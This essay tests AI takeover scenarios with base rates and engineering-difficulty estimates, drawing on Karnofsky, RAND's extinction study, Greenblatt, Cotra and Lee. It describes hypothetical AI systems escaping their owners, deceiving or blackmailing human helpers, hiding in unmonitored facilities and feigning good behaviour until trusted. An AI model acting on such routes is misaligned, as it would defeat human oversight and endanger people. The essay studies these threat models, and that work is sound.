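# Base rates and engineering difficulty as tests of AI takeover scenarios

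## What a takeover scenario claims and what can be tested

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's resources and decisions, and humans cannot regain it. A takeover scenario is a sequence of steps by which this could happen. Many scenarios begin with a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some end in human extinction, but a takeover could also leave everyone alive with no say in how the world runs. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates extinction and takeover separately. It measures takeover as the share of humanity's resources that AI comes to control, and notes that a takeover could in theory even increase human potential.

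Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so takeover scenarios have to be judged indirectly. One way is to use a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among similar past cases. The set of cases used to calculate it is called the reference class. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident record of other drivers in the same city, and narrows the class further if it knows the driver's age or type of car. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% per year. Raising the threshold to 10% of the population lowers the rate to 0.2% per year. Such a rate can serve as a prior, the probability someone holds before considering evidence specific to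 the case.

The other way is to look at what the scenario requires people or machines to build. Engineering difficulty is the time, materials, equipment, experiments and skill needed to make a technology work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example that a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe. It argues that people who predict what advanced AI will invent have thought hard about how capable the AIs might be and very little about how hard the inventions are.

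### A scenario without superintelligence

Readers most easily dismiss takeover stories that depend on inventions nobody has made, usually molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of machines by placing atoms or molecules one at a time). A story that doesn't require such inventions makes a better test case. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published one in 2022, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes.

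Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. He sets motive aside by assuming that humans, "for some weird reason", keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether the attempt would succeed. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older argument, in which an AI with "cognitive superpowers" out-plans, out-hacks and out-invents everyone, but he thinks the danger does not depend on such abilities. The AIs in his own scenario can do roughly what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer.

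What they have is numbers. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing it would take to train a human-level system and how much to run one afterwards. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single elementary calculation. He assumes about 10³⁰ FLOP for training and about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running one copy. Whoever trained the system could spend the same amount of computing on running it, and would get

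10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that is some 300 million copies working side by side. By Karnofsky's comparison, several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

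The copies earn money by trading, doing research and writing software, and use it to rent computers that run more copies. Some look for ways to run on less computing power, which also allows more copies to run. They recruit human helpers with deception, blackmail, useful inventions, or honest promises of better treatment. They need helpers because, as long as the copies run in a few known data centres, people can attack those centres or cut the power. So the AIs look for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property and servers that officially belong to a human ally, where they can work without anyone checking on them. From there they build military equipment, break into the computer systems that control other people's equipment, or develop weapons, until they can overpower everyone else. This is easier if companies and armies have already put AI in charge of robots and drones for ordinary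 commercial reasons, which Karnofsky expects.

He thinks the scenario is still plausible if humans are cautious and run only a few such systems. A single AI that escapes its owners can hack or rent enough computing power to copy itself, find a few allies and start earning money. From outside, this may look like a group of people running a trading business.

Karnofsky answers the objection that an AI has no body by imagining a population of skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast. If they tried to bring down civilisation using only the Internet, he argues, we would be right to worry. Another objection is that many companies and governments would each have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. He replies that this offers no protection if the AIs side with each other. That is true, but it leaves open whether they would, and Karnofsky has since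 given that question more weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in coordination between AIs at different companies. His scenario had also largely shifted from conquest to infiltration. He thought that the best early strategy for such AIs might be to behave perfectly and wait while people handed them more and more responsibility, and that an ordinary bioweapon would be one of the worst, because it would alarm everyone without giving the AIs control of anything. (By then he worked at the AI company Anthropic, which his wife co-founded and in which he has a large financial stake.)

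The estimate of "several hundred million" copies is also weak because it accounts for a computer's speed but not its memory. José Luis Ricón makes this point in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) by trying the same calculation on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Going by operations alone, he finds that the roughly 1,000 chips that trained GPT-3 could run about 125,000 copies at once. But each copy takes up 350 gigabytes and each chip holds 32, which leaves room for about 90. The second figure is probably too low, since a data centre can pass many conversations through one loaded copy at the same time. Still, a gap of three orders of magnitude is a good reason not to treat the original estimate as a measurement.

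Ricón does not think the gap matters much. He thinks one system with human-level intelligence would be dangerous enough if it also had great speed, perfect memory and better planning than any person. He rules out nanotechnology and an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter, and he limits the system's persuasiveness to that of the best human con artist. He likens the resulting system to the entire staff of Google, able to share thoughts directly and think 100 times faster than normal. He believes it would threaten humanity's existence if people left it alone for long enough.

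Neither writer's scenario requires exotic technology or superintelligence as defined above, though Ricón's telepathic Google comes fairly close to superintelligence. Both scenarios still rest on substantial assumptions. Karnofsky's requires AI that can do everything a skilled remote worker can, is cheap to run, and nearly always sides with other AI against people.

### Five claims inside the word "plausible"

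People who disagree about whether this scenario is plausible may not disagree about how likely it is, because the word "plausible" is vague. A RAND Corporation scientist writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that AI researchers in surveys see human extinction as "a plausible outcome" of AI development, which could mean anything from "I can't rule it out" to "I half expect it".

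On the weakest reading, a takeover scenario is logically possible, meaning that it does not contradict itself. Almost any story meets this standard, so meeting it counts for little. A few critics reject the scenario even on this reading. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted on Nintil, calls the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless, and anyone who agrees will find a scenario built on it confused before considering how likely it is. Ricón answers that generality can mean the ability to reach many different goals, which humans clearly have to a greater degree than monkeys. Karnofsky's version requires even less, only software that can do the jobs remote workers do.

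A stronger claim is that physics allows the takeover. This claim is well supported for the running scenario, because human brains show that matter can think at a human level, and the rest of the story uses servers, bank accounts, factories and drones, all of which exist.

Saying that something can be built by a known route is a stronger claim than saying that physics allows it, and this is where many engineers disagree with many philosophers. Ricón cites the physicist David Deutsch for the view that people can achieve any transformation the laws of physics do not forbid, provided they have the knowledge. Ricón finds this too simple, because the laws may forbid more than anyone can prove from first principles and because building physical things is hard. In Karnofsky's story, the early steps have routes that people already use. Criminals break into computers for money, and Ricón mentions a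 Brazilian meat-packing company that paid $11 million in 2021 to get its American operation running again. Renting servers under a helper's name requires no invention. A reader could accept these steps and still doubt the military one. Karnofsky gives examples of how an AI headquarters might arm itself, but he calls that part of his essay "necessarily speculative" and does not work out how many factories it would take, what they would make, where the parts would come from, or how long it would take the neighbours to notice.

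Even if someone did write the route down, we would still need to ask whether evidence supports the scenario. That means asking whether anyone has observed AI systems doing what it requires of them, such as earning money unaided, getting past security, or cooperating with another company's models. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use "plausibility" in this sense, to mean the strength and direction of the evidence, and say that they do not mean a probability. A person could therefore accept that a workforce of AI experts would know how to set up a headquarters and still think that the case for such a workforce rests only on argument.

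The last claim is that the scenario is likely. Someone may accept the evidence for every separate ability and still reject this claim, perhaps because they expect the large cloud companies to keep their data centres secure or AIs from rival firms to report one another. According to the international review described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, experts' views on the likelihood of AI operating outside anyone's control vary widely. The probability also depends on what is being estimated, since a takeover by any route can be much more likely than any one detailed story.

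Some worried writers would object to this ordering, because they think a takeover can be likely even if nobody can name the route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, coined the term "Vingean uncertainty" for cases where an observer can predict that a much smarter player will win but not how. Anyone who plays Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, is in that position. Ricón accepts the example but doubts that it carries over to the real world, which is far noisier than a board game and whose physics we roughly know. He expects the details of an AI's plan to surprise us but the main steps (getting resources, protecting itself, hacking, bribing) to look familiar. Whoever is right about superintelligence, Vingean uncertainty does little to support Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs are about as clever as skilled people. If skilled people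 cannot find a route, more minds of similar ability may find one by searching harder, but we cannot assume they will.

### Which test answers which claim

A base rate helps estimate how likely a takeover is without specifying how it would happen. An assessor can count how often large catastrophes have happened, or how often a newly dominant species has driven out others, without knowing anything about servers or drones. This is useful when the mechanism is in dispute, but it can't show whether any particular plan would work. Freitas-Groff treats such figures as starting points to be adjusted, as good forecasters do in other fields. The main objection is that there may be nothing suitable to count. According to AI as Normal Technology, extinction by AI has no usable reference class, and past animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligence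 or lose control of it. This objection is stronger for extinction by superintelligence than for the running scenario, parts of which have human precedents. Karnofsky compares his AIs to a population that keeps quiet until it sees a real chance of a successful revolt. Revolts have happened often enough to count, although past rebels could not copy themselves as AIs could.

An engineering estimate examines a mechanism but doesn't produce a probability. Epoch AI proposes defining a specific technology, making explicit assumptions about the AIs (how many there are, how fast they run, what physical equipment they can use), and estimating the time or resources they would need. Applied to Karnofsky's story, the question might be how long 300 million expert-level copies with a few rented factories would take to produce enough drones to defeat an army. The answer could be a number of years, or a list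 of machine tools that the headquarters could not buy without attracting attention. We could use either to judge whether the step is buildable, but not whether anyone will take it.

A scenario about merely human-level AI is also worth testing because a positive result would apply to smarter AIs too. According to the Epoch AI essay, if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could as well. A negative result would leave open what a superintelligence could do, but it would identify the extra ability that people worried about takeover would have to argue for.

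Neither test measures whether an AI would want to take over. Karnofsky assumes that it would, and Ricón gives his imagined system an openly destructive goal. Karnofsky defends his assumption by arguing that very few things could end civilisation if they tried, so anyone about to create one should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely an AI is to try. A sceptic who thinks AI systems will almost never act together against people can accept every figure in the scenario and still put the chance of a takeover close to zero.

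## Deciding what the AI must achieve: extinction or control

Karnofsky's word "defeat" covers both killing everyone and merely controlling them. Any judgment of how hard a takeover would be has to specify which outcome it means, because killing everyone would take much more work. The AI would have to find the crews of submarines and the people of remote islands, and then keep its power stations running without human staff. If it only had to control people, it could ignore the submarines and keep the power station staff at their posts.

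### RAND's test of the hardest outcome

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, takes extinction as the outcome the AI must achieve. RAND, an American research organisation, published it in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and summarised it in Scientific American, says the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician had to set aside their scepticism about AI before they could begin. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. A single convincing scenario would have refuted it.

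The study counted an AI as successful only if every human died, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors was a failure. As Karnofsky did, the study set motive aside and asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried. It then examined how far an AI could push three dangers that people already worry about: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Nuclear war turned out to be the least threatening of them by this standard. Suppose an AI could launch all 12,000 or so warheads that nine countries own. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. The result would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild.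 *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the full report at length, including its finding that there is "no plausible way" for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction by this route.

Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer illustrates how demanding extinction is with a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. In a world of 8 billion,

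8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

people would remain, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get down to 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million. The arithmetic is a little generous to humanity, since the 800,000 would not live together. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors in the middle of a collapsed economy, and the full report accepts that a small remaining population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

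Even so, the authors thought that lethality close to 100% was probably achievable. The main obstacle they saw was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach every one of them. The authors could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

They concluded that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary warming, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. Vermeer writes that a mass of these gases smaller than the mass of plastic people make each year would leave nowhere habitable. An AI would have to organise production on that scale and hide it from international monitoring. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, the authors call this "a true extinction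 threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and add that they are unsure what part an AI would play in it.

Vermeer's summary is that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. That seems fair, but the study is less reassuring than its hypothesis sounds. It clearly ruled out extinction only in the nuclear scenario. The word "conclusively" in the hypothesis also sets a high bar, since a threat can be serious even if nobody can prove that it would cause extinction. The study covers only known dangers, and critics object that a very capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to those. They are right that this leaves a gap, although known dangers are the only ones whose effects anybody can calculate.

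### Four requirements, and why each one matters

The authors used the three cases to list what an AI would need to exterminate humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective. It would have to control the physical systems that create the danger, such as the means of launching weapons or the plants that make chemicals. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. And it would have to keep running with no humans to maintain it.

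Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They considered the objective necessary because none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. Each takes a long series of deliberate steps, and an AI with some other goal would have no reason to continue once the damage was done. An AI without control of physical systems could not carry out its plan, and one that could not deceive people would give them time to stop it. An AI that depended on human maintenance would break down before it finished, because it would still have to hunt the last survivors after society had collapsed and the technicians were gone. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

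The last requirement, operating without human labour, is probably the hardest to meet today. Ajeya Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that if every human stopped working, output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero. Farms have more machinery than ever, but they still need people to run it, as do power stations and data centres. According to RAND's report, if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that exterminated humanity under present conditions would therefore also destroy itself.

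### The reply that conquerors rarely kill everyone

The study's critics think it tested the wrong outcome. People who seize power by force, they argue, seldom do so by killing all the inhabitants. They show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. The critics' example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, then surrendered. The dead of Rotterdam were

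1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01%

of the population, or about one person in 8,000. RAND's imaginary disease kills 99.99% of humanity and still fails to cause extinction, while Germany took control of a country after killing about 0.01% of its people in one city.

The example shows that controlling a population can require far less killing than exterminating it. But the figure leaves out the soldiers who had died in the preceding days of fighting, and the Dutch were facing an invading army as well as bombers. The critics also chose a case that suits them, and a single conquest can't show how often conquest works.

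The critics add that extinction could come later. An AI in secure control could use any method, over any length of time. This weakens RAND's argument more than the Dutch example does, because it changes the list of requirements. The four requirements apply to an AI attacking a free population that can still stop it. Once the AI is in control, it no longer has to hide, and it already commands the physical systems. It could also use human labour for decades to build the machines that would eventually replace it.

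An AI might cause human extinction without having it as an objective. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs had already seized effectively all power. He guesses that everyone would die in about 25% of such cases, and that on average about half of the people now living would die. He attributes about 15 of those 25 percentage points, the largest share, to industrial growth. AIs that build factories and power plants without limit could make the Earth uninhabitable, killing people as a side effect. AIs that specifically want humans dead account for only about 4 points.

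Greenblatt's estimate is no higher because he thinks the AIs would give up very little by sparing people. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and would take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, so even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might be enough. He thinks there is around a 70% chance that such a preference exists and is enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were impatient, or were competing so fiercely that none of them could accept the delay.

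Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, they show that a person can take AI takeover seriously and think extinction would probably not follow. Using a different method, Freitas-Groff also found that the expected degree of AI control was well above the probability of extinction. So even if RAND's result is entirely correct, it is evidence about extinction under particular conditions and only weak evidence against a takeover.

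### Would people surrender to an AI that needs them?

When the Dutch surrendered to Germany, Germany had tens of millions of citizens of its own. It wanted Dutch workers and factories, but it could supply its own soldiers, officials and engineers, and it would have survived if the Dutch had refused to work. An AI has no such population. Its copies can plan and give orders, but it depends on people to drive trucks and repair cables. Before anyone surrenders, it also needs some force of its own to threaten them with, and people have to believe that they will be safer if they obey.

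They may not believe it. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees with Greenblatt on this point. He thinks people would fight back and would be unlikely to let an industrial expansion kill them unless they had lost all their power almost at once. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. If Levin is right, the Rotterdam example is a poor guide to how a struggle with AI would end, because the Dutch could expect most of their country to survive the occupation.

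Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has made the fullest sceptical case about physical control. In 2023 he argued that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks, or replace failing servers. In a reply to a reader, he also addressed the military step in Karnofsky's scenario, asking what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would actually do.

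The AI could not simply build weapons factories, because in most developed countries a large factory needs a permit and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. A deserted island would offer more privacy, but somebody would have to build ports and airports there first, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world might produce a lot of small arms, but a global war takes heavier equipment. Lee concedes that a superintelligence might think of something he can't, but he thinks governments would notice any non-state group trying to build a top-tier military and stop it long before it became a global threat.

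This is a strong argument against an AI that has to raise an army from nothing and in secret. It is much weaker if people have already put AI in charge of their armies. Lee agrees, and finds it "totally plausible" that people who put AI in charge of everything would be in trouble if it turned on them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. Karnofsky's later scenario of infiltration starts from the same danger. The disagreement is mostly about whether people will hold back from giving AI this much control. Cotra expects that they won't, at least in the AI industry, because companies that make chips and run data centres will save time and money by automating.

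### How many people an AI needs

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes the end point of that process, a population of AI systems that could survive and multiply indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. In Planned Obsolescence she writes that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing every last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". But she also thinks that AIs could plausibly take over the world before then and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

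In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee argue about how soon AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra says this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee bases his caution on robots he has reported on. About six years earlier, he visited a university where small robots were delivering lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough. He expects humanoid robots to spread even more slowly. No robot matches the human hand's sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run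 for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

He also thinks that much of what workers know isn't in any textbook. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and manuals behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will work out unfamiliar jobs by reading and by trial and error. She suspects that their "brains" limit today's robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would make the existing bodies useful, and manufacturers already produce thousands a year. She also thinks a superintelligence might not need robots at all, if it could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines. Lee doubts that even very intelligent systems could discover such technology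 quickly.

Neither Cotra nor Lee has counted how many people AI depends on now. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number over time. The number matters for control as well as for extinction. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers, spread over thousands of mines, factories and power stations, has to keep most of a modern economy running, while one that needs only a few thousand could get by with a small group it has bribed or threatened. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far soon, because so many jobs, such as mining a vital material in Chile, need a person on site for the last 1% of the work.

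### What dependence protects people from

The strongest argument for Lee's view is that workers could block an AI from taking control. Tens of millions of people can stop repairing the machines, and an AI with no robots to replace them would need their labor too much to kill them or drive them all away. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes every important decision and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them what to do. He thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, but he doesn't think people would put up with it.

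History gives some reason to doubt this. Kings depended on peasants for food, and occupying armies have lived off the harvests of people who hated them. Depending on people's labour limits what a ruler can do to them, but it has rarely prevented anyone from ruling. A strike works only if most workers join it, and an AI that ran the communication networks would be well placed to stop them from organising. A strike would also hurt the workers themselves, because the power stations that supply data centres also supply hospitals. Many workers might not even know they were working for an AI if their instructions came from an ordinary company and their wages arrived on time.

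So the Dutch surrender applies in part to an AI seeking control. Such an AI does not have to kill most people or replace them with robots, and if it needs workers, it has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. But it cannot assume it will have the kind of force that made the Dutch surrender. It would have to build that force, which Lee argues would be very hard to do unnoticed, or people would have to hand it over.

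An AI's dependence on people would also protect them less over time. *The Intelligence Curse* compares a future economy run by AI with countries that live off natural resources, where governments neglect their citizens because the money comes from the resources and not from taxing people's work. The paper is about powerful actors in general, who would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI did the work, but the same would be true of an AI in control. People who survived a takeover because they were useful would become less safe as machines became able to do more jobs.

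Many disasters would fall short of both extinction and lasting control. RAND's nuclear war scenario is one, if the survivors still govern themselves. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Such harm is reversible only in that humans keep the power to recover. It is also the easiest outcome to cause, since the AI does not have to win or even survive.

| Outcome | What an AI would need | Could it still depend on human workers? |
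|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A way to kill everyone, including isolated communities, and either enough secrecy to finish before people stop it or secure control beforehand | No. It would have to power, repair and replace its own hardware |
| Lasting control | Enough force, or enough authority handed over by people, to defeat resistance, and a way to prevent a general refusal to work | Yes, for as long as enough people keep working |
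| Large but reversible harm | Access to a dangerous system, or influence over people who have access | Yes. The AI might shut down as a result of the damage |

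## Choosing a reference class and calculating a base rate

No AI takeover has happened, so a base rate for one has to come from other kinds of cases. In 2023 Freitas-Groff collected six kinds of past cases that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. For each, he worked out how often the result was extinction, how much the newcomer came to control, or both. He calls this a rough, non-academic exercise, and as far as he knew nobody had tried it before.

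The ranges below cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control | Reason to use it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | Almost 0 to 50% | Writers on AI risk already argue from it, and their claims about intelligence should hold for animals too | Disease and hunting killed the animals, and AI may work differently |
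| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 to 0.06% | No estimate | It compares AI with other things that people say could kill everyone | An AI can pursue a goal and an asteroid can't |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 5 to 50% | They pool many minds, so in a sense they are smarter than any one person | They consist of people, so it is unclear who controls what |
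| Earlier inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 1.3 to 17.8% (chance of transforming the world) | AI is plainly an invention | Somebody has to decide which inventions looked threatening |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 34 to 69% (share of the economy) | Future AI will descend from them | They have killed too few people to support a forecast |
| Product defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 59% | No estimate | Good data exist | A faulty car is very unlike an AI with the wrong goals |

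Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the other reference classes. He finds existing AI systems the least useful guide to extinction. When he wrote, AI had killed people in a few dozen incidents at most, and none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the deaths. He gives the weighted average of the estimates for AI's share of the economy as 30.5%, but this is below the lowest estimate in the range, which is impossible for a weighted average.

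### Why extinction and control come out so differently

Freitas-Groff combines the classes and puts the prior for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of 0.03% to 4%. He gives 5% to 60% for AI control of the resources humans now have, with an average of 16% to 26%.

Each average is a range because he calculates it in two ways. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, while very small estimates pull the geometric mean down. For extinction, the two means differ by a factor of more than 100.

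The rate for control is higher than the rate for extinction mainly because the two are measured differently. Extinction counts only if it is complete, which has never happened to humans, while control is measured in shares, and large shares are common. Government spending in the United States is about 44% of GDP, corporations hold more than half of the world's assets, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. Freitas-Groff uses all of these figures to measure how much "superhuman" organisations control, although few citizens would say that their government has taken over from them in the relevant sense.

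A figure of 20% could mean either a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything or a certainty that AI will run a fifth of the economy on human orders. He told a reader that he meant how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do, and that people could keep their autonomy by deciding what the systems do. He guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future. The 5% to 60% therefore can't be read as the probability of a takeover that humans cannot reverse.

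### Dividing by eight apes or 450 primates

The species comparison matters most, and it can produce almost any base rate. Between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. If superhuman AI would affect humans as humans affected those species, the base rate is 50%.

But other apes are clever too. They use tools and have large frontal lobes, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has driven another species extinct. So he also spreads the human figure over all eight species of great ape, or over all 450 or so primates:

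50% ÷ 8 ≈ 6.3%

50% ÷ 450 ≈ 0.11%

Much of the argument about AI risk depends on whether to divide by eight. Doing so treats superhuman AI as an ape picked at random, but the worry is that it would resemble humans, the one ape that did the damage. Without the division, the estimate relies on a single case.

Even in that case, the extinction rate varies by region. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the Berkeley AI researcher Steinhardt sorts extinctions from roughly the same period by location. Southern Africa and Arabia lost about 5% of their larger mammal species, while Australia and its neighbouring islands lost about 67%. African animals had time to develop defences because they evolved alongside humans, but Australian animals met skilled hunters all at once. The rate also rises with body size, from 10% for the smallest animals in the table to 79% for those weighing over a tonne. Classing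 humans by weight alone would put them in a group that lost 36%. That rate is no harder to calculate than the others, but weight alone is a poor basis for choosing a reference class.

Some readers suggested the other human species that our ancestors met as a closer match. Freitas-Groff thought that perhaps one of about 18, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, which would give a base rate of about 6%. But he found the evidence too unclear to include.

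### Calculating a rate when nothing has happened

No invention has caused human extinction, so dividing extinctions by inventions gives a base rate of zero. But ten or even eighty inventions without an extinction are too few to justify a rate of exactly zero. The usual remedy is to start with a probability distribution over possible rates and update it on the evidence.

Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown probability *p* of causing extinction. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution describes what somebody believes about *p* before looking at history. It gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to

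*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). It works as though the person had already seen *a* extinctions and *b* escapes. If *n* inventions then arrive and *k* of them cause extinction, the new mean is

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Freitas-Groff sets *a* and *b* to 0.5, a common choice that statisticians call the Jeffreys prior. It starts with a mean of 50% and puts most of the weight near 0 and 1. Since *k* is zero, the estimate is

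0.5 / (*n* + 1).

To find *n*, he went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could make up a story ending in something like extinction. His results imply about ten broad categories, or about 80 inventions counted singly. That gives

*n* = 10: 0.5 / 11 ≈ 4.5%

*n* = 80: 0.5 / 81 ≈ 0.6%

Seemingly trivial counting decisions, such as whether the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb are one invention or two, change the base rate sevenfold when repeated across the list.

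The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of *p* as equally likely and gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). Someone who thinks that threatening inventions are usually safe might prefer Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has a mean of 1%.

| Prior | Mean before counting | After 10 inventions | After 80 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
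| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The choice of prior keeps mattering here, although a prior normally fades as evidence builds up. With no extinctions to add, the numerator is always *a*, so two people who start with different values of *a* will still disagree by about the same factor after a thousand inventions. Freitas-Groff thinks his figure is probably best read as an upper limit, since it starts from even odds and ignores how long humans have survived.

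He also asks how large *p* could be before our survival became surprising. The chance of getting through *n* inventions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 1% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*),

which is 37% for ten inventions and about 5.6% for eighty. So ten escapes don't rule out a very dangerous world.

All of this treats our survival as ordinary evidence, which it may not be, because no one can observe their own extinction. Suppose 1,000 planets each develop ten threatening inventions. If *p*, the chance that each invention causes extinction, is 30%, about 28 planets will still be inhabited. If *p* is 0.1%, about 990 will. In either case, historians on every inhabited planet will count ten inventions and no extinctions. A historian could argue that being alive favours the lower value, since far more planets would then have historians. Whether that inference is sound depends on disputed rules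 for reasoning about one's own existence.

### Disasters with survivors

One way around the problem is to count disasters that leave witnesses. The yearly rate of 2% for disasters that kill 1% of humanity comes from Steinhardt's list, whose 11 entries since 1500 are six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster in fifty years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

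Steinhardt's rate for disasters that kill 10% of humanity, 0.2% a year, is an extrapolation, because no event on the list since 1500 was that deadly. He noticed that a disaster ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. Two older plagues offer a rough check. The Plague of Justinian killed about 15% of humanity in the 540s, and the Black Death killed 27% in the 1340s and 1350s. Two such events in 2,000 years would give a rate of 0.1% a year, half his figure, though early records are poor.

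The pattern probably doesn't hold for extinction, where it would give a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 1% in fifty years. It already overestimates the frequency of smaller disasters, predicting 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, while Steinhardt found 0.08. RAND's analysis also suggests that the last survivors are much harder to kill than the first victims. And because the data are about famine, plague and war, the result would be a rate for those causes, not for AI takeover.

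The causes of these disasters may be more useful than their frequency. Steinhardt observes that they either started out large, as droughts do, or had a way of growing, as germs do by copying themselves and armies do by coordinating. He doubts that new technology in general raises the risk much, because none of the many things people have invented has yet caused a catastrophe of this size. AI worries him because software can copy itself and AI systems might learn to coordinate and seek power.

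### Coups

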